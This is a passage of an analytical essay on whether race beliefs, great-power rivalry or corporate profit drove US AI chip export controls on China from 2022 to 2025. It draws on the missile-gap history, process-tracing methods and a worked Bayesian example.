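Within months of taking office, Kennedy nevertheless persuaded Congress to pass two additional spending bills that together raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent. The historian Christopher Preble argues that his administration perpetuated the myth of the missile gap to justify this build-up. In 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and reported no sign of a crash programme. It still recommended increasing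 America's land- and submarine-based missiles from 122 to 1,887 by 1967, while the Navy and the Air Force wanted 3,569.

McNamara's stated reason was no longer that the United States was behind. He wanted enough missiles to destroy Soviet bases after a Soviet attack, and some protection in case Moscow built faster than expected. His reasons then changed from year to year. An internal comment on his 1963 plan, which the State Department has since published, compared three years of proposals:

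| Year of plan | Main reason given | US missiles planned | Most urgent Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Destroying Soviet forces | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963 | Certain destruction of Soviet society | 1,972 | 750 |

The number of urgent targets fell by more than a third, while the number of missiles hardly changed. The comment's author suspected that McNamara had chosen the smallest force the armed services would accept. This fits what Kaplan reported about the Minuteman, the main land-based missile. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had settled on 1,000 of them, McNamara replied, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to."

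The author also found that the case for 1,200 Minutemen instead of 950 depended on six unfavourable assumptions all being correct. Even if each were as likely as not, the chance of that would be one in 64. Yet the author, an official writing in private, did not press for fewer missiles, partly because the immediate saving was small and partly to avoid "presenting a target to Goldwaterism", that is, for public criticism by the hawkish senator Barry Goldwater.

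The missile build-up outlasted the belief in a missile gap that had helped to justify it. By 1963 the services' demands and the worry that Moscow might catch up were enough to sustain it. But the belief had its own influence earlier, when it helped to put missiles at the centre of an election. The services also got far fewer missiles than they asked for, perhaps because the gap had disappeared. The historian John Prados told an audience at the Kennedy Library that the gap's disappearance led Washington to cut back the Minuteman programme.

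### Aschenbrenner and Altman

Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy in *Situational Awareness*. He later started a hedge fund that invests in the industries that would supply it. Unless he was already planning the fund, it can't have been his reason for believing the argument. But he had worked at OpenAI, so he already had a stake in AI.

The fund is good evidence that Aschenbrenner expects spending on AI to grow. It is weaker evidence that he believes in the race, because an investor who thought the race was a myth but expected Washington to believe in it would buy the same shares. The fund also gives him a reason not to change his mind. Like the participants who knew their roles before they read the documents, he now has a stake, in his case a financial one, in what new evidence about AI shows. Even if he wrote the essay without this bias, it could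 affect how he defends it now.

In 2017, Altman reportedly warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while requesting public money for OpenAI. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. That is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't show that Altman knew it was false. China published its plan to lead the world in AI that same year, and he may have heard a rumour and believed it. He may also have repeated it without much caring whether it was true, in which case he was neither quite lying nor convinced.

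Altman's audience was also unusual, because intelligence officials could look for the project themselves and could turn him down in private without anyone accusing them of letting China win. A senator who hears a similar claim at a public hearing has neither advantage.

The fact that someone profits from a claim tells us little about whether they believe it. Obvious conviction doesn't settle much either, because motivated reasoning produces real conviction. It would help to know where Altman heard about the Chinese project, whether he mentioned it to people who had no money to give, and whether he stopped mentioning it after officials found no evidence of it. We could compare what Aschenbrenner tells his investors about China with what he wrote in his essay. We could also see whether he would support an agreement with China that, by his own reasoning, made the United States safer but reduced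 the value of his fund.

Even private records may not show whether someone believed a story that served their interests. In a secretly recorded meeting, McNamara told Kennedy that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" had created the myth of the missile gap. Kennedy replied that he had helped to spread it himself, as "a patriotic and misguided man", and the others laughed. He had no reason to think the public would ever hear the tape, but we still can't tell from it whether he had believed in the gap when he campaigned on it or was joking about something he had doubted all along.

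## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

What governments do is often no easier to interpret than what people say. Even a secret recording can't settle what Kennedy believed about the missile gap, and most of what governments do in the AI competition fits every explanation. When a senator gives a hawkish speech about China and votes for a bigger AI budget, constructivists can say that the senator believes in the race, realists that China has become strong enough to worry about, and political economists that a company in the senator's state sells software to the Pentagon.

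A fact helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Researchers can look for such facts within a single case by process tracing, which means checking whether the steps a causal claim requires actually happened. Jacobs (2013) argues in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* that anyone who claims a belief shaped a decision has to show that the decision-makers held the belief, that they applied it to the decision, and that it did not simply reflect their material circumstances. If officials thought China was racing to superintelligence only because accurate intelligence told them so, Jacobs would treat China's conduct, not the belief, as the cause.

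### Four kinds of test

How much a clue proves depends on whether we would almost certainly find it if the explanation were true, and whether we might easily find it even if the explanation were false. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 2016; first published in 1997) uses these two questions to sort tests into four kinds.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, but passing it proves little. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the crime, but so were thousands of innocent people. The claim that fear of losing a race to AGI caused the Huawei restrictions of 2019 fails a hoop test, because few people in Washington then thought AGI was close. The claim that this fear contributed to the chip controls of October 2022 passes, since Transformer reports that concern about AGI was part of the reasoning behind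 them. Passing shows only that the belief was present when and where the decision was made.

In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports an explanation, but not finding it only slightly weakens the explanation. For example, a historian might find a memo from the summer of 2022 in which officials reject milder export controls because they might let China reach AGI first. That memo would be hard to explain unless belief in a race had influenced the officials. Failing to find such a memo would be much weaker evidence that the belief had no influence, because officials don't write down all their reasons.

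Most evidence about the AI race is what Van Evera called a "straw in the wind", meaning it is too weak to decide between the two explanations. For example, OpenAI mentioned China many times in its advice to the White House, but it could have done so out of fear of China or to get policies it wanted anyway.

Passing a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single clues this strong are rare, but Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, shows that several weaker ones can together achieve the same result. He uses a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies from a savage blow to the head. Holmes clears one suspect because only someone in the trainer's household could have drugged the stable boy's dinner. He rules out suicide because nobody could hit themselves that hard. The remaining explanation is that the horse kicked the trainer, and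 a few mostly inconclusive clues suggest why.

Sherlock Holmes's method of elimination works if the list of suspects is complete and only one of them is guilty. Neither condition holds for explanations of the AI race, where fear, rivalry and profit could all have contributed to the same decision. *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier’s 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) endorses work by Zaks showing that rival explanations aren't always mutually exclusive. A memo about AGI would therefore be good evidence that belief in a race influenced a decision, but it wouldn't be evidence against the influence of chip revenue.

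Collier also warns that the strength of a test depends on what the investigator assumes. Suppose the minutes of every meeting about a chip control survive and none of them mentions AGI. If we assume that officials who cared about AGI would have mentioned it, the explanation that belief in AGI drove the control fails a hoop test. If we think they kept quiet for fear of sounding like science fiction, the silence is only straw-in-the-wind evidence against that explanation.

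### People in the same position

A better way to isolate a belief's effect is to find people who have the same interests but disagree. Craig Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, used this design to explain why six Western European governments set up the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, in the 1950s. France's choices were pivotal, and other scholars had argued that economic and military pressures left it little alternative to the EEC. Parsons found that French politicians and officials under the same pressures disagreed about what to do. Some wanted a community with powers over its members, some wanted looser cooperation that included Britain, and some wanted ordinary alliances and trade deals.

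The disagreement divided parties and even single offices. Hervé Alphand, who headed a section of the Foreign Ministry, supported the plan for a European coal and steel community in 1950, while his deputy joined an attempt to turn it into a weaker organisation. When the French parliament voted on a European army in 1954, the Socialists split 50 to 53. Party, region and industry could not explain these divisions.

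Parsons then checked whether policy changed with the person in charge. In 1954, under Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France, who preferred loose cooperation with Britain, France helped create a loose defence organisation that included Britain. Two years later Guy Mollet, who wanted a strong community, became prime minister and negotiated the EEC against the wishes of most of his ministers. French business representatives had voted unanimously to move the talks to a weaker body. Because Mollet had come to power on other issues, Parsons concludes that Mollet's beliefs decided which kind of Europe France chose.

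This last step is slightly weaker than Parsons suggests. The French president could have picked the more popular Mendès France again, but he chose Mollet partly because Mollet shared his view of Europe. If people who share a belief help each other into office, we can't treat a change of office-holder as an accident.

For the AI race, we might compare two officials in the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, who have the same rank and duties and don't expect to work for a chipmaker later. One thinks AGI will determine which country leads this century and wants to ban the sale of a chip to China. The other thinks AI resembles electricity and would allow the sale under licence. China's strength and Nvidia's potential losses are the same for both officials, so they can't explain the disagreement. If many such pairs disagreed, and the policy changed when one official replaced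 the other, we would have good evidence that belief mattered.

We could also compare companies with similar revenue from China. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip exports, but we can't infer much about beliefs from that because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic doesn't. Two chip designers that each earned a fifth of their revenue in China would be a much better pair, especially if one accepted the export controls and the other fought them. We might also compare members of Congress from the same party who have similar donors and similar employers in their districts.

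Comparing Trump officials who disagreed about AGI is a better test than comparing the Biden and Trump administrations, because the change of administration also brought new donors and advisers. The officials compared would need to have had similar duties and similar ties to industry. Ideally, an official would leave for a reason unrelated to AI, such as illness, and a successor with different beliefs would have the same staff and budget and face the same lobbyists.

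Comparing even a perfectly matched pair of officials might not tell us why their beliefs differ. One of the two Commerce officials might fear a Chinese breakthrough because an AI company had lobbied that official and not the other. The belief would then have changed the policy, but the company's interests would have acted through it. Parsons treats the origin of a belief as a separate question from its effects. That is reasonable for a historian of the EEC, but to explain the AI race we also need to know where the belief came from.

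The design also can't detect a belief that everyone shares. If all officials in an office took the race for granted, they would argue only about details, and we might wrongly conclude that belief had little effect. Parsons accepts that, for this reason, the method probably underestimates the influence of ideas.

### What each explanation predicts

Shared beliefs sometimes show up in what people fail to say. Jacobs studied the officials who designed Germany's public pension scheme of 1889. They thought of it as a form of insurance, so they wanted to build up a fund, and the surviving records contain no discussion of whether a later government might raid it. The fund was gone within 30 years. Opponents of the fund had every reason to raise the danger, and the transcripts are fairly complete, so Jacobs infers that viewing the scheme as insurance kept anyone from thinking of it. Similarly, an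 official who opposed a chip control could have argued that a lead in AI might not last. If full minutes showed that nobody ever did, then even the opponents probably assumed that a lead would last.

The table lists six observations that could help tell the explanations apart. Its last column describes the case where profit motives influence policy directly, without anyone being persuaded first.

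| What to observe | If race belief drives policy | If great-power rivalry does | If profit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents compared with public speeches | Officials discuss a lasting lead in private too, and it affects which option they choose | Private papers weigh military and economic strength, whether or not they mention AGI | Revenue and contracts matter more in private than in public |
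| Conduct when profit and belief conflict | Believers accept losses to stay ahead | The state overrules companies to protect its relative power | Companies and policy follow the money |
| News that China is weaker or less interested in AGI than expected | Effort falls only if people change their minds | Effort follows China's measured strength | Effort continues while it pays |
| A new office-holder with the same interests but different beliefs | Policy changes | Policy changes little | Policy changes little |
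| Disagreement among people in the same position | Common, and matches what they think AI will do | Rare, or about details | Rare, or about details |
| Order of race talk and financial interest | Talk often comes before the interest | Talk follows changes in China's strength | Talk starts or changes after the interest does |

Private documents are useful because the reasons politicians give in public are biased in a predictable direction. Politicians have an incentive to give reasons that sound good for the country, as Jacobs notes, so they are more likely to cite the danger of losing to China than a donor's request. Public speeches will therefore make profit look less important than it is. Jacobs's best example of private evidence is Khong's study of the Vietnam War, which found that American officials repeatedly compared Vietnam with Munich and Korea in private. But private records can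 also mislead, because people try to win arguments in private meetings too and may keep records with future readers in mind.

If people's incentives change and their belief doesn't, the belief is unlikely to be an excuse. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept cutting tariffs even as America's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. Jacobs, drawing on work by Judith Goldstein, cites this as evidence that these politicians believed in free trade. A comparable test for an AI company would be whether it kept describing the race the same way after a new rule made that description bad for its business.

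News about the rival is harder to interpret. Realists expect a government to relax when it learns that its rival is weak, but sincere believers may explain the news away. If the policy doesn't change, it could be because officials still believe in the race, or because belief never had much influence on the policy. We would need to know what officials thought before and after the news, as well as what they did.

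In ordinary politics, belief and interest seldom conflict. Jacobs explains that voters and organisations choose representatives who already share their views. A member of Congress from a conservative district is more likely both to be a sincere conservative and to lose their seat if they vote like a liberal, so either fact could explain a conservative vote. Similarly, AI companies can choose lobbyists who believe in the race, and an administration that wants to build data centres can appoint advisers who think the country's survival depends on them. The lobbyists' and advisers' beliefs would then lead to the same conduct as their employers' interests.

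### A worked example

Belief and interest often coincide, and they clearly diverged on only a few occasions. We can use Bayes' rule to check how much those occasions prove. To update the probability of each explanation, we multiply its starting probability by its likelihood, meaning the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

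Suppose, for illustration, that belief in an AI race, great-power rivalry and profit are the only possible drivers of US policy, and that they start out equally probable. The government then imposes an export control that hurts American chipmakers, and later reverses it in a way that helps them, roughly as Washington has done with chip sales to China. If belief or rivalry drives policy, the control is fairly likely and the reversal is unlikely. If profit drives policy, the opposite is true.

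| | Race belief | Great-power rivalry | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the control | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the control | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood of the reversal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the reversal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

For example, a third of 0.7 is 0.233 and a third of 0.2 is 0.067. The three products after the control add up to 0.533, and 0.233 divided by 0.533 is about 0.44.

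Someone who had seen only the control would have thought profit a poor explanation, but after the reversal it is nearly as probable as the others. Although each event looked like strong evidence when it happened, together they have barely changed how probable each explanation is.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest measuring evidence in decibels, like sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between its likelihoods under two explanations. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's judgement that people can't reliably notice less than one decibel of evidence. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, when it is a thousand times as likely under one explanation as under the other. The control counts for about 5.4 decibels in favour of belief over profit, and the reversal for about 4.8 in favour of profit,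 which leaves about 0.7 in favour of belief.

Belief and rivalry stay equal throughout because the example gives them the same likelihoods. Ten more controls of the same kind would make profit look very unlikely but still not separate the other two. To separate them, we need evidence that is more likely under one than the other, such as a policy change when a believer replaced a sceptic in the same job. If we gave such a change a likelihood of 0.6 under belief and 0.2 under each of the others, the probability of the belief explanation would rise from 0.35 to about 0.62.

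The results depend heavily on the numbers we choose. A control that hurts chipmakers may help other American companies, such as AI developers whose Chinese competitors need the chips. If we raised the control's likelihood under profit from 0.2 to 0.4 for that reason, profit would become the most likely explanation, at 0.46 against 0.27 for each of the others. Starting points also matter. Someone who began 60 per cent sure that profit drove policy would finish 56 per cent sure. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that numbers like these are partly arbitrary. They think the exercise is useful mainly for showing people exactly where they disagree. Here, the disagreement would probably be about which companies gained from the control.

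We also have to judge each new piece of evidence given what we already know. The government had to impose the control before it could reverse it, so if profit drives policy, we have to explain why chipmakers failed to prevent the control but later got it reversed. A likelihood of 0.6 for the reversal may be fair if they had started lobbying harder, but it is probably too high if their influence had not changed.

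### Different explanations in different periods

The example assumes that a single explanation holds throughout. But belief might have driven the control while profit drove the reversal. This mixed explanation would predict both episodes well, with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.6. Fairfield and Charman advise anyone who thinks of a new explanation partway through the analysis to start again and include it. If all four explanations start with equal probability, the mixed one ends with a probability of 0.51.

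That result overstates the support for the mixed explanation, because we invented that explanation after seeing what happened. We could fit any history perfectly by naming a new cause whenever policy changed, so it is sensible to give the mixed explanation a lower starting probability. If it starts at 0.1 and the others at 0.3 each, it finishes at 0.26, level with belief and rivalry. We could be more confident in it if we had independent evidence of a change between the two decisions, such as new officials who doubted that AGI was close or chipmakers who had gained better access to the White House.

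Parsons's history of the European Economic Community (EEC) is a good model of an explanation that changes over time. The Cold War and the need to rebuild made some kind of European cooperation almost unavoidable, and leaders' beliefs then decided its form. In 1957 Charles de Gaulle, who wanted ordinary alliances, privately promised to tear up the new treaties once he returned to power. He returned the next year but kept the EEC, because West Germany's friendship now depended on it and because it excluded Britain.

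De Gaulle's decision suggests that a president who doubts AGI is coming could keep a predecessor's chip controls even if belief in AGI had helped create them. By the time that president took office, Chinese companies might have begun replacing American suppliers and allied governments might have passed matching rules, so abolishing the controls would no longer restore the earlier situation. The best time to look for a belief's influence is therefore when a government is choosing between new policies, before any of them has created interests that help keep it in place.

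### The missing evidence

Parsons could study such a moment because forty years had passed. By then French diplomatic files were open, many participants had written memoirs, and de Gaulle's former foreign minister was willing to give an interview. We know about McNamara's changing reasons for building missiles because the State Department eventually published the internal papers. Historians of the AI race have very little such material.

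The most valuable American records would be the drafts and minutes behind the chip controls, especially any that list options officials rejected. American agencies can generally keep papers classified for 25 years, and some for longer, so those from 2022 may not appear until the late 2040s. Companies don't have to publish their internal papers. Their board minutes and messages to lobbyists could show whether executives worried about China before they decided what to ask the government for, and whether they told investors anything different.

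Researchers can already interview people who took part in these decisions, but those people want to look public-spirited. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating an interview as evidence that someone said something, and then working out how likely they were to say it under each explanation. A former official would probably say that the chip controls were about national security whether or not it was true. We would learn more from one who admitted that their office had privately thought AGI was decades away, or that a call from a chipmaker had changed the rule.

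Researchers could also ask a group of officials every six months how soon they expect AGI, whether they think a lead would last and what they believe Beijing is trying to do, and promise to keep the answers sealed for ten years. Answers given before a decision would be far more useful than memories of it, because nobody would yet know which beliefs would be needed to justify the decision.

The gap in evidence is worst on the Chinese side. To learn whether American talk of a race made China compete harder, we would want records of the discussions in which Chinese leaders set the budgets for chips and AI, and the intelligence reports they read beforehand. If those documents quoted American speeches about permanent dominance, constructivists would have nearly conclusive evidence. If they dealt only with the loss of foreign chips, we would conclude that Chinese leaders were responding to American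 policy and not to talk of a race. Beijing is unlikely to release such documents soon, so we have to infer what its leaders believe from how they spend their money and from their public statements, which they write partly for foreign readers.

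## Has fear of China's progress or chip revenue decided US chip policy?

American officials have left a better record than Chinese ones, and its most useful part concerns chips, because belief in a race and business interests usually support the same policies but conflict there. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, earned 21 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). To keep those chips from Chinese laboratories, Washington had to hurt one of America's most valuable companies.

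Since then it has both restricted the trade and reopened parts of it:

| Nvidia chip | What Washington decided about sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100 and H100, its best chips in 2022 | Restricted them in August 2022 |
| A800 and H800, which Nvidia modified to comply with the 2022 rules | Banned them in October 2023 |
| H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July |
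| H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia did not weaken for China | Agreed in December 2025 to license sales |

### What the 2022 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, introduced the first countrywide chip controls on China on 7 October 2022. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making chips. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, and the limits on AI chips took effect two weeks later.

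Transformer wrongly adds model weights to this list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Washington first restricted them in January 2025. The mistake matters because restricting weights in 2022 would have meant that Washington already saw AI models themselves as what it was competing over. The 2022 rule on chips is harder to interpret because chips have many uses besides AI.

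The bureau gave military reasons. It pointed out that China was quickly developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second and have military uses. It wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

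Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He mentioned AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing but did not mention AGI, and he called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy just as necessary for national security.

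AI played a larger part in the reasoning behind the new doctrine than the speech suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a history that draws on interviews with former officials, explains that a two-generation lead is safe only if old chips can't do the work of new ones. Old chips can train AI models if a developer links enough of them together and can afford the electricity. Most officials assumed that China would manage this.

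### The officials who thought about AGI

A handful of people brought this reasoning into government. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, named them in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* as Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. They arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would determine progress in AI. For Buchanan, the strongest evidence was a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which described mathematically how models improve when trained with more computing power. WIRED, as summarised by Transformer, also traced the controls to a few people who had worked together before and during the administration.

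There is evidence that some officials believed not only in scaling laws but also that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they expected certain technologies, above all AI, to bring disproportionate gains to the countries that acquired them first, and saw restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), two journalists recalled private conversations in which Biden's most senior officials judged every decision by whether it would "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The journalists said this was why the administration had imposed the chip controls. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan held a planning exercise on an AI arms race with China, in which the arrival of AGI was one possibility.

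The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the chip controls, traces them to "compute governance", an idea AI safety researchers developed for limiting dangerous uses of AI by restricting hardware. According to the essay, a general concern about misuse became a concern about China in 2021 and 2022, particularly about what China might do if it reached AGI first.

Much of this evidence comes from after the decision. Axios published its account more than two years after the rule, and ChatGPT had changed how Washington talked about AI by then. An official who said in 2024 that the aim had always been to beat China may have been describing what he had come to think. And "the AI punch" could mean either AGI or just better AI. Sullivan's exercise did take place in the year of the decision, but governments also plan for events they think unlikely.

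Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and he recalls that the team cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking when arguing for them. We should be a little careful with his account too, because a former official has good reason to present a disputed policy as one that almost anyone could support. Hindsight may have led some witnesses to exaggerate the role of AGI and others to play it down.

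Sullivan had more influence than anyone else on the team, and he held an intermediate view, weaker than the strict race belief. In mid-2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that while in office he had taken very seriously the possibility of AGI within a few years, though he did not consider it inevitable. He said the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid giving a competitor something it could use to gain a military advantage. Large language models then changed officials' view of what they needed to restrict. He wanted the United States to reach powerful AI first, but he did not expect an end state in which one side simply wins.

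### A case for the controls without AGI

The military argument can explain why the rule is so broad as well as why it exists. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the older American policy of selling chips to Chinese businesses but not to the Chinese military. China's policy of military-civil fusion made that distinction very hard to enforce. If a seller can't tell whether a civilian customer will share its chips with the military, the only reliable way to keep chips from the military is to sell to no one in China.

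The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives, and he seems to have accepted the controls for this reason. Officials had an initial plan by late 2021, but the administration argued over it for months. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. Former officials say this made it easier to act. They also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production.

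Others doubt that the military argument was the real reason for the controls. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that it was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", and that the controls were really about economic competition. He thinks the Chinese military would get the computing power it needed whether or not China could buy the H20. Ball joined the government in 2025, so he is better placed to say what Trump's officials thought than what Biden's did. But his objection also applies to the 2022 controls. If an army needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry, a ban on sales to the whole country will hurt the industry much more than the army.

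Officials inside the administration, who weren't selling chips, also disagreed about chip controls. The National Security Council (NSC), the Pentagon, and the State and Energy departments wanted strict controls. The Treasury was the most vocal opponent, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared some of its doubts. Treasury officials thought that China would catch up whatever Washington did, that a ban would speed up its work on its own chips, and that China would be easier to bargain with if it still depended on American technology. A senior Treasury official attributed the dispute to different views of the world. The Treasury's responsibility for trade also gave it a reason to oppose controls, but both sides served the same president and faced the same China, and they disagreed partly because they expected different things from AI and from Chinese industry.

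I think the small team's belief that computing power was the key to AI made a real difference in 2022. It led officials to focus the restrictions on AI chips and gave them a reason to hurry, because if AI improves steeply with more computing power, an early delay has large effects later. Without that belief, Washington would probably have added more Chinese companies to its existing restrictions. I'm much less sure that the team needed to believe in AGI. Officials who held the same view of computing power, and who expected AI to become extremely useful to armies and spies, could have written the same rule.

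### Three years in which Nvidia lost

Nvidia and similar companies lobbied hard against the controls, in what one National Security Council official called a "scorched-earth campaign", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also reports that the lobbying and the argument between departments delayed the decision and made the first rule more cautious, but the rule still went ahead.

Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which stayed just within the limits. In 2023 officials debated for months whether to ban those too. The Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the White House and three other departments refused. The rule of 17 October 2023 covered many more chips by measuring computing power per unit of chip area as well as total computing power. In December 2024 the administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory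 that AI chips depend on, and extended its controls on chipmaking equipment to machines made abroad.

If chip revenue had decided policy, Nvidia would not have lost three times in a row. But these defeats hurt it less than it might seem. Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 even as China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent, so its total sales must have more than quadrupled. The controls limited its growth in China when it had eager buyers elsewhere. A government can more easily defy a company that is prospering anyway, so we can't tell whether Biden's officials would have been as firm if Nvidia had been shrinking.

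Commercial interests had more effect on the details. The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, cooperated up to a point and argued for narrow rules. One person familiar with their discussions told The Wire China that this had let them keep doing "a ton of business in China". A former Commerce official said that Nvidia, by contrast, "wanted no line to be drawn". The governments of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the equipment, also resisted, and the December 2024 rule exempted both countries. Critics of the rule thought such compromises had ruined it. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, suggested that China might already have stockpiled enough to make parts of the rule obsolete.

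A political economist could also point out that some American companies gained from the controls, since a Chinese AI developer without good chips is a weaker competitor. The NSC did use informal contacts with leading AI laboratories when it assessed the risks, but such contact is not the same as lobbying. In 2022 those laboratories were also far smaller than Nvidia, so they would have been an odd choice for Washington to favor if it was simply serving industry.

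### The rule that tried to cover the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system. Companies could sell chips freely to about 20 allies, with limits to most other countries and not at all to adversaries, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). Officials said the rule would keep AI from helping China's military. It also restricted the export of model weights, as Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI* explains.

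This rule, more than any other chip rule, looks like the work of people who believed in a race to AGI. It limited sales to friendly countries to stop China from obtaining or using chips there that it was not allowed to buy, even though the limits could have cost American companies a great deal. One former official compared the idea to a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers.

But Michael Horowitz, who in 2018 had compared AI to electricity and expected early leads in it to shrink, also worked on the rule as a Pentagon official. He may have changed his mind by 2024, or he may have supported the rule because chips could be diverted to China, which he says both parties then saw as the biggest risk. He also saw the rule's main drawback, telling The Wire China that the more Washington restricts sales, the more room it could leave for Chinese companies.

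Nvidia condemned the Biden administration's chip rule as a "regulatory morass". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in May 2025 that it had to be scrapped if America was "to win the AI race", and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had withdrawn the rule. Both administrations gave keeping America ahead as their reason, Biden's for writing the rule and Trump's for withdrawing it.

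### Winning by selling

Sacks wanted the world, including China, to run on what he called the American technology stack. Chinese developers who use American chips write their software to suit them and get used to the accompanying tools. Chinese chipmakers then lose customers they need in order to improve, while American companies earn money they can spend on research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed that American companies should not sell advanced AI technology to China's military, but argued that shutting those companies out of the whole Chinese market would harm American security as well as business (ITIF, 2025).

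The argument assumes that China will be content to stay dependent on American chips. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, thinks it won't be. She told The Wire China that selling the H20 gave China "a bridge" from its present shortage of chips to its long-term goal of making its own. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made China less likely to stay dependent by saying on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Chinese officials took offense and told developers not to buy the H20.

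Major technology companies began to argue openly for giving China access to America's leading AI hardware only after Washington had begun to relent. None had dared to suggest it in March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI plan. Still, the stack argument can look like Nvidia's sales pitch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went directly to Trump, and when the president called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025, two analysts noted that this sounded much like what Nvidia had been saying in private.

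But Biden's Treasury, which had no chips to sell, had made much the same argument. The argument also makes sense for anyone who doubts that AGI is close, as some of Trump's advisers did. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being imminent. Its February claim that AI progress had reached a plateau has become very hard to defend over the rest of the year, but its conditional argument still holds. Sacks could therefore have believed the stack argument without any lobbying from Nvidia.

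### Three months in 2025

The stack argument explains the timing of the policy changes much less well. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Trump, Sacks and Lutnick were in office throughout. They may have become more confident in the argument, but there is no sign in the record that they changed their minds about AGI between April and July.

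Huang's lobbying may explain the change, but so may China's control of rare earths, metals that American industry needs for magnets. When China suspended rare earth exports that spring, Washington responded in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some exports. If the H20 decision was part of the same bargaining, the government was trading one source of power for another, as a realist would expect, and Nvidia's profit was a side effect.

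The people who might have objected were also leaving. In April Trump fired David Feith, who ran technology policy at the NSC. The administration later closed the whole technology directorate, which had done much of the work on Biden's controls. A belief can lose influence because its supporters lose their jobs, even if nobody changes their mind. But Feith's firing followed a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer and may have had nothing to do with the dispute over chips.

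Judging by the 15 per cent arrangement, Trump probably did not believe the H20 might help decide which country dominated the world. The government would get $150 million for every billion dollars of chips Nvidia sold, which is a trivial sum to Washington, and nobody who thought the chip that important would sell it for so little. If he thought the chip was obsolete, he could see the deal as a way to raise money without giving up anything important. However, an administration official defended the outcome on security grounds, pointing out that the H20 now required a licence and had not needed one under Biden.

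### From the H200 to December 2026

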